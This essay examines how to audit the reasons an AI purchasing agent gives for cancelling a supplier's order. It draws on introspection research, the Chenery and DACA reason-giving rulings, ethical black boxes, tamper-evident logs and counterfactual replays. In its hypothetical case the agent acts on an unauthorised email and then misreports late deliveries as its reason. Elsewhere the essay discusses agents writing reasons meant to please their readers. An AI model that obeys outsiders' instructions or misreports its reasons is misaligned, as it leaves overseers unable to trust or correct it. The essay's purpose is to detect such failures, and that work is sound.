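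Other recent evidence is also divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's internal states were about 5% better than another model's at predicting whether its factual answers were correct, on questions where the models disagreed. This shows the states contain extra information, but not that the model can report it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results "mixed", which seems right. The experiments give some support to the strict view's claim that a model can know itself from within, but much less to the idea that it can use this knowledge to explain a past decision.

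### Four readers of one log

A direct test would start with decisions whose motivating reasons the researchers already know:

1. They prepare many supplier files that contain several considerations, such as late deliveries, a cheaper rival and an unauthorised email.
2. They run the agent repeatedly on each file, then remove one consideration at a time. They keep the files in which removing one particular consideration nearly always stops the cancellation and removing the others doesn't.
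3. They give the log of a cancellation to a new session of the same model, a later version, a different model of similar ability, and a person who knows purchasing.
4. They ask all four why the agent cancelled, and count how often each names the right consideration. None of the readers may rerun the agent, since that would just repeat the second step.

The considerations must be ones the agent could take as reasons. Otherwise, the test might establish only a cause, like the position of the stockings. The researchers should also use each model in turn as the agent, as Binder and colleagues did, so that they don't mistake general ability for self-knowledge.

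A model may also answer differently when asked about "you" than about "the agent", perhaps because it tends not to admit its own mistakes. The researchers could check this by telling the original model that the log is another agent's, and telling the other model that the log is its own.

They would need to repeat the test with the full transcript, since the five entries fit every reason equally well. Everyone who reads the transcript can see the late deliveries, the rival's price and the email, but has to judge which of them would have persuaded this agent, and self-knowledge should help with that judgment if it helps at all.

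It is hardest to predict how well a later version of the agent would read the record. When Binder and colleagues altered the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model's trained self-explanations can follow its current behaviour instead of the original model's. A later version might therefore explain Monday's cancellation by the reasons it would act on now. But a closely related model can also share the agent's advantage. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76.2 out of 100 on itself, an earlier Llama of the same size scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Each model received the feature itself as input, which no log could supply.

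No published study appears to compare all four readers. Karvonen and colleagues ran an experiment close to part of that comparison. They planted cues, such as the user's opinion in a moral dispute or a professor's opinion in a quiz, and asked Qwen3.5-397B "why did you answer X?" They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same transcript and asked why "the model" had given that answer. In half the cases the cue had changed Qwen's answer, and in the other half Qwen would have given the same answer without it.

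| Cue | Who explained the answer | Named the cue when it had changed the answer | Named the cue when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| User's opinion | Opus | 100% | 100% |
| Quiz hint | Qwen | 38% | 3% |
| Quiz hint | Opus | 91% | 36% |

When the cue was the user's opinion, neither model could tell the cases apart, since Qwen never named the cue and Opus always did. Across both kinds of cue, Qwen was right 59% of the time and Opus 64%. After training on explanations that experiments had supported, Qwen reached 68%. Opus is the more capable model, so this isn't a fair test of privileged access. Qwen was also continuing its own conversation instead of reading a log in a new session.

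The quiz results still suggest that when an agent says a hint changed its answer, this may be stronger evidence than an outsider saying so. If the agent doesn't name the hint, that may be weaker evidence that the hint had no effect. When Qwen named the hint, the hint had changed Qwen's answer about 93% of the time, compared with 72% when Opus named it. When Qwen didn't name the hint, the hint had still changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 12% for Opus. Privileged access isn't needed to explain this pattern, since an outsider equally reluctant to blame the hint might show it too.

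### If the agent has no advantage

If the new session reads the log no better than others do, its answer deserves no more weight as evidence than theirs. The employee should then choose a reader for its accuracy, whether or not that reader is the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), for example, describes a framework that turns an agent's recorded steps into a structured report and then into a short account for users.

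She may even have a reason to prefer an outsider, because a new session of the same model is likely to share the old one's weaknesses. If Monday's session mistook the email for one from a manager, Tuesday's session may do the same and report that a manager ordered the cancellation. Asking ten sessions wouldn't remove this problem, because they could all make the same mistake.

A small advantage, like the one Mayne and colleagues found, would make the agent's answer slightly better evidence than another reader's, but it would not justify accepting that answer when the inbox or the delivery history contradicts it.

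The agent's answer could still matter as a commitment, if a model can make one. Another company's model might explain the cancellation more accurately, but it won't handle the supplier's next order. A stored promise to check with an employee before cancelling again can be useful even if the agent was wrong about why it cancelled on Monday.

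## What a record must contain to support the giving of reasons

If the record contains no trace of a reason, no reader can recover it, however well the reader knows the agent. The company could avoid this problem by having the agent record its reason when it cancels the order on Monday. Government agencies in the United States have worked under a similar rule since 1943.

### Reasons given at the time

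The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering a utility holding company's plans to reorganise, the company's officers and directors bought some of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that they had paid a fair price, but it refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company and allowed them only what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

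The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule for officers and directors. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, its long experience of how much power managers have over reorganisations. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to deal with abuses of that power, but said the order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done," and would not uphold it on a ground the Commission hadn't relied on.

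The Court contrasted this with an appeal from a lower court. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeal court can supply the right reason and let the result stand. But Congress had left it to the Commission to judge what was fair to investors, so a court that supplied that judgment would be exercising the Commission's discretion.

In the purchasing agent's case, too, others can supply only part of the decision later. Anyone can check on Tuesday whether the contract allowed the company to cancel after three late deliveries. But the company had left the agent to judge whether four late deliveries were bad enough to drop this supplier. A judgment first made in Tuesday's session isn't a report of one the agent made on Monday.

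Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds Congress never stated, so the rule is not a general principle about decisions. But an AI agent that holds limited powers on someone else's behalf seems closer to the Commission than to Congress.

The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended DACA, a programme that let some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children work and protected them from deportation. Her memorandum gave one reason, that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, defended the decision with further reasons, including a wish to show that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone. The Court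 refused to consider them. It held that the department could explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but couldn't defend the 2017 decision with reasons added later.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave three arguments for being so strict. People can respond in good time only to reasons they have heard, the public can trust that the reasons weren't chosen to win a lawsuit, and critics don't have to answer reasons that keep changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule should restrict only an agency's lawyers, not its officials. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker."

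The same reply applies to Tuesday's session. It may well count as the same agent that cancelled the order on Monday, but that doesn't entitle it to present new reasons as Monday's. It can decide on Tuesday to leave the order cancelled, for any reasons it finds good, as long as it presents this as a new decision.

However, the rule only determines which reasons an agency must defend. An official who acted from a private motive but recorded a respectable one would have to defend the recorded one, and a court could uphold the decision without learning of the private motive. Recording a reason at the time therefore protects better against later invention than against insincerity or self-deception.

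### A flight recorder for robots

Engineers have proposed similar records for machines. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that such a box would record the states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that does its ethical reasoning, and so let an investigator discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision.

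That might work for a robot whose governor follows rules that engineers wrote and can read. A language model has no separate governor, and researchers could only partly interpret a recording of its activations.

The British research project RoboTIPS built and tested the ethical black box between March 2019 and February 2024, according to its *project information*. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) describes the team's working versions for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The team also staged a mock accident, and RoboTIPS reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role in it. In 2025, members of the team published work on using data recorders to investigate psychological harm from robots.

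Winfield, van Maris and colleagues' *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) sets out a draft standard for what a robot should record. It includes a field for decisions, which holds a code for what the robot decided and then a reason, such as "obstacle detected" for a left turn. But both the field and the reason within it are optional, so a robot could meet the standard by recording only data such as wheel angles and battery levels.

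Two other features would cause trouble in a dispute. When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so the relevant records may be gone by the time someone complains. Each record also carries a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the record's contents to reveal accidental damage. But the standard specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which isn't designed to stop someone from altering a record and calculating a new code to match.

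Winfield and colleagues wanted the box to receive data from the robot without affecting what the robot did. They also hoped it would help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", and they admit in a footnote that these aims conflict, because a robot that consults its own box is no longer independent of it. The purchasing company can largely avoid the conflict by giving Tuesday's session a read-only copy of the record and no power to place or cancel orders. The session can then explain the cancellation without changing the record or acting on it.

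### Proof of what happened

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a much stronger safeguard against tampering. Its system, PunkGo, calculates a fingerprint for each entry in an agent's log, using a function chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two different entries with the same fingerprint. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then keeps pairing the results until only one, called the root, is left. If anyone changes an entry, the root changes.

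This also allows a short proof that an entry belongs to the log. With 10,000 entries there are 14 rounds of pairing, since 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000. To recalculate the root from one entry, a checker needs only the fingerprint it was paired with in each round. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so the proof is 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports.

The log records who acted, what kind of action it was, what it affected, its content and the time. It has no field for a reason. Whoever creates an agent must declare its purpose, but only once, and a purpose such as "handles purchasing" would be equally true whether the agent cancelled an order because it was late, to get a lower price or because of an email. The supplier could therefore receive mathematical proof that the agent opened the contract and then cancelled the order, and still not know why it cancelled.

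Laws that require logs may leave the same gap. As Zhang notes, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and operators to keep the logs for at least six months. A company could record every event in the cancellation without recording a reason for it.

The proof also depends on who controls the computer. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control could stop the software, change the entries and rebuild all the fingerprints. In a dispute with the supplier, the company has that control. It could protect itself from suspicion by sending each day's root to an outside auditor. If it then altered and rebuilt the log on Tuesday, the new root would differ from the one the auditor received on Monday night. Zhang's system can export its roots for this purpose, but does not yet compare them with copies held elsewhere.

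### Seven things to record

A useful record begins with **the considerations before the agent**, meaning everything in its context when it made the decision, such as the delivery dates, the contract and the full text of the emails. Without this, the agent in Tuesday's session might defend the cancellation by citing a late delivery that nobody entered in the files until Tuesday morning, or might never learn that the email existed. The software should copy this material into the record instead of relying on the model to list it, because a model that leaves the email out of its reasoning may also leave it out of the list.

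**The options the agent rejected** should come next. In the DACA case, the Attorney General objected to benefits such as permission to work. Duke could have ended the benefits and kept the protection from deportation, but she gave no reason in her memorandum for ending both. The Court compared this to an earlier case about a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The regulator decided that the seatbelts were ineffective and dropped the whole rule without considering whether to require airbags. The purchasing agent could likewise have warned the supplier or asked for a discount. If the record doesn't show whether it considered these options, a later session can present an oversight as a choice, for example by saying that a warning would not have been enough.

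The agent should then name **the consideration it took as decisive**. Most decisions have several true considerations in their favor, and without this entry anyone defending the cancellation can pick the most presentable one. The agent should also state what would have changed its mind, such as "I would have kept the order if only two deliveries had been late." A later session can then answer a supplier who asks whether one late delivery would have been enough, and other people can test the statement as a prediction.

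Sometimes an agent isn't free to decide the point at issue, so the record needs **the instruction or authority it relied on**. The Attorney General's legal conclusions bound Duke by law, and the Court examined only the choices that remained hers. Similarly, when an agent correctly applies its company's rule, the company should answer for the rule. The entry should identify the instruction, who gave it and how the agent checked that person's authority. Without this entry, people may blame the agent for someone else's rule, or mistake an outsider's order for the agent's own judgment.

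A fifth requirement is **proof that the entry preceded the act**, since a reason the agent writes after cancelling may be a defence of what it has done. The software can refuse to send the cancellation until the reason has a numbered entry in a tamper-evident log. This shows that the agent wrote the reason first, though it may have decided to cancel before writing anything.

People and later sessions will want to add to the record. The software should leave the original entry unchanged and store each addition separately, labeled as a later revision, with its author, date and evidence. Otherwise a later session may mistake a guess added afterward for the original reason. The memory system that Lee and colleagues designed works roughly this way, since it never alters the original run, and they describe its account of the run as an interpretation, not a verified explanation. The rule in the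 DACA case suggests also labeling whether a revision states the original reason more fully or gives a new one.

Finally, the company should keep **enough of the model's state and input to replay the decision**. It needs the exact version of the model, the model's instructions and available tools, the settings that control randomness, and a copy of everything the model read. Without these, nobody can test whether the reason the agent gave made any difference to the decision. A company that rents its model also depends on the developer to keep that version running, which OpenAI had not done for METR's investigators.

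### Monday's record

Suppose the purchasing agent had kept such a record on Monday. By the end of the day it might have looked like this:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Considerations before the agent | Four of the last ten deliveries were late; the contract allows cancellation after three; a rival is cheaper; an email tells the agent to cancel. Full texts attached. |
| Options rejected | Warning the supplier; asking for a discount |
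| Decisive consideration | Late deliveries. "I would have kept the order if only two had been late." |
| Instruction or authority | The contract's clause on late delivery |
| Order of entries | The reason is entry 4 and the cancellation is entry 5; an auditor received the day's root |
| Later revisions | None |
| Replay | Model version, instructions, tools, settings, and the context from just before the agent opened the inbox |

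In Tuesday's session, the agent can now answer most of the supplier's questions, including why it cancelled, what else it considered and how much lateness it would have accepted. The supplier might well be satisfied, and nothing the agent says would concern the company. But the employee responsible for the agent notices that the first row includes an email the agent doesn't mention again, so she asks for a replay.

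### Replaying the cancellation

The company's engineers connect the agent to a copy of the purchasing system so that the replay doesn't cancel any real orders. They restart it from just before it opened the inbox and let it redo the whole task. They don't keep the reasoning it wrote on Monday, because that text could carry a deleted fact forward, as the edited traces did in the experiment with the locked file.

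They run the agent 20 times on the original files, 20 times with the delivery dates changed so that nothing was late, and 20 times with the email removed. The results are invented:

| Version of the files | Times the agent cancelled |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 of 20 |
| No late deliveries | 19 of 20 |
| No email | 2 of 20 |

The record includes the unchanged runs because agents don't always do the same thing twice. When Lee and colleagues reran an agent that had no memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, even though the tasks hadn't changed. A single run without the email would therefore have shown very little.

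Changing the delivery dates made no clear difference. The agent kept the order in only one of those 40 runs, and that run had to fall in one group or the other. Removing the email made a large difference, with 20 cancellations in one group and only 2 in the other. If the email had no effect, that split would occur by chance about once in 600 million times.

The agent nearly always cancelled when no delivery was late, so lateness was not necessary. It was usually not sufficient either, even combined with the lower price, which was in the files throughout: the last row shows that the agent rarely cancelled when the deliveries were late but there was no email. Since it cancelled in 2 of 20 runs without the email, there is about a one in ten chance that it would have cancelled on Monday anyway.

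The replay also contradicts the agent's prediction. The agent had written that it would keep the order if only two deliveries were late, but it cancelled 19 times when none were. The agent may not have been lying, just as the shoppers were not lying when they praised the stockings. Still, the employee should no longer tell the supplier that it lost the order because of late deliveries.

She can add a dated revision with the results of the replay and leave Monday's entry unchanged. She can tell the supplier that the contract entitled the company to cancel, but that its agent seems to have acted on an email from someone with no authority. The company then has to decide afresh whether to reinstate the order. It should also find out who sent the email and search for other orders the agent cancelled after similar messages.

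### What a replay can miss

The results could easily have been less clear. If the agent had cancelled in all 20 runs of every version, the email and the late deliveries might still have mattered. Either one might have been enough to lead the agent to cancel when the engineers removed the other.

They could test for masking by removing both considerations together. If the cancellations stopped only then, each consideration would have been masking the other. Testing every combination of three considerations would require 2³ = 8 versions of the files, or 160 runs at 20 runs each. Ten considerations would require 1,024 versions and more than 20,000 runs, so in a complicated case someone has to choose which combinations to test.

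Even a complete set of runs may not show why the agent cancelled on Monday. One agent might obey the email as soon as it reads it and check the delivery history only when there is no email. Another might always consider both and find either sufficient. Both agents would cancel in every run unless the engineers removed both the email and the delivery history. The company could truthfully say that either one would have led the agent to cancel, but it would have to look in the agent's reasoning for signs of which one did.

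Something can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. The replay shows that the cancellation depended on the email, but not that the agent took the email as an instruction. An urgent tone in the email might instead have made the agent impatient with suppliers in general, which would be more like the effect of position on the shoppers.

The engineers can narrow this gap by changing what the email asks for. If the agent keeps the order when the same sender, in the same tone, tells it to keep the order, it is probably responding to the instruction. If it cancels anyway, something else about the email is causing it to cancel. They should also read the reasons the agent gave in the 19 runs where it cancelled although no delivery was late. If it cited the price in some and an obscure clause of the contract in others, it was probably justifying a decision it had already made.

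Editing the files can also make them contradict each other. If the email complains about late deliveries but the edited delivery history shows none, the agent may notice and behave differently as a result. The engineers need to read the edited files together before they trust the counts.

### Cost

Justice Hugo Black made the main objection to such records in his dissent in *Chenery*. He thought the Commission's grounds were already clear, and he found it hard to imagine how requiring it to use more words would make its purpose any clearer. He also thought a demand for detailed findings could bog down administrators "in a quagmire of minutiae".

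Software can record most of what is needed quickly, by copying what an AI agent reads as it works. Zhang measured a typical delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds per action. The statement of reasons takes longer because the model has to write it. Replays take the longest, and the three versions above took 60 runs, but the company needs replays only when someone disputes a decision or when it wants to check a sample.

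Black's objection has more force against writing out reasons for everything. An employee who had to read the rejected options for every order of paper clips would soon stop reading. The company could save the agent's inputs for all its actions and require stated reasons only for those that are expensive, hard to reverse or harmful to someone outside the company. Sometimes an order that seemed trivial will turn out to matter, and the company will have no stated reason to consult, but it can still run a replay from the saved inputs.

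### Privacy

A replay needs the full text of what the agent read. To reconstruct Monday more faithfully, a company has to keep more of the private correspondence in the inbox, including messages from people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

The company can reduce the risk by storing the texts apart from the log, under stricter access, and putting only their fingerprints in the log. It should add random characters to each text before calculating the fingerprint, or an outsider could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. When the time for disputes has passed, the company can delete the texts without changing the log. After that, nobody can replay the decision from the company's files, but anyone who kept a copy of the email can still prove it was the one the agent read.

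The supplier doesn't need to see the inbox either. An independent examiner could run the replay and report the counts, along with the text of the one email that mattered. The supplier would have to trust the examiner, but that is easier than trusting the company. Some conflict between privacy and explanation will remain. If a company deletes its inputs after a month, for example, nobody can run the replay for a supplier who complains later.

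### Reasons written to please a reader

An agent that knows people will read its reasons may write the ones they would like to see. The Commission's response to *Chenery* makes this worry more serious. It looked at the case again, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the order in 1947. The Commission may have been sincere both times, but a cynic could say that it had only learned from the Court's first decision what to write.

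One answer is that even an insincere reason exposes the company to awkward questions about larger suppliers who are just as late. The American rule is useful to courts for the same reason, since they can't read officials' minds. But this answer doesn't help the employee, because the email remains undiscovered.

The company might try to make the agent's entries harder to fake, for example by having the software block any cancellation for which the agent names an authority who isn't on a list of managers. That would stop an agent that openly treated the email as an order, but it would not have stopped the purchasing agent, which cited a genuine clause in the contract and never mentioned the sender.

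Replays are a better check because they don't rely on what the agent chooses to write. Every month, the company could replay a random sample of cancellations, disputed or not, and test the agent's statements about what would have changed its decision. If these predictions held in 45 of 50 cases, the employee could give the next recorded reason a good deal of weight, but if they held in only 20, she would know to look in the inbox first. The company should not reward the agent for how convincing its reasons sound, since that would train it to write convincing reasons whether or not it acted on them.
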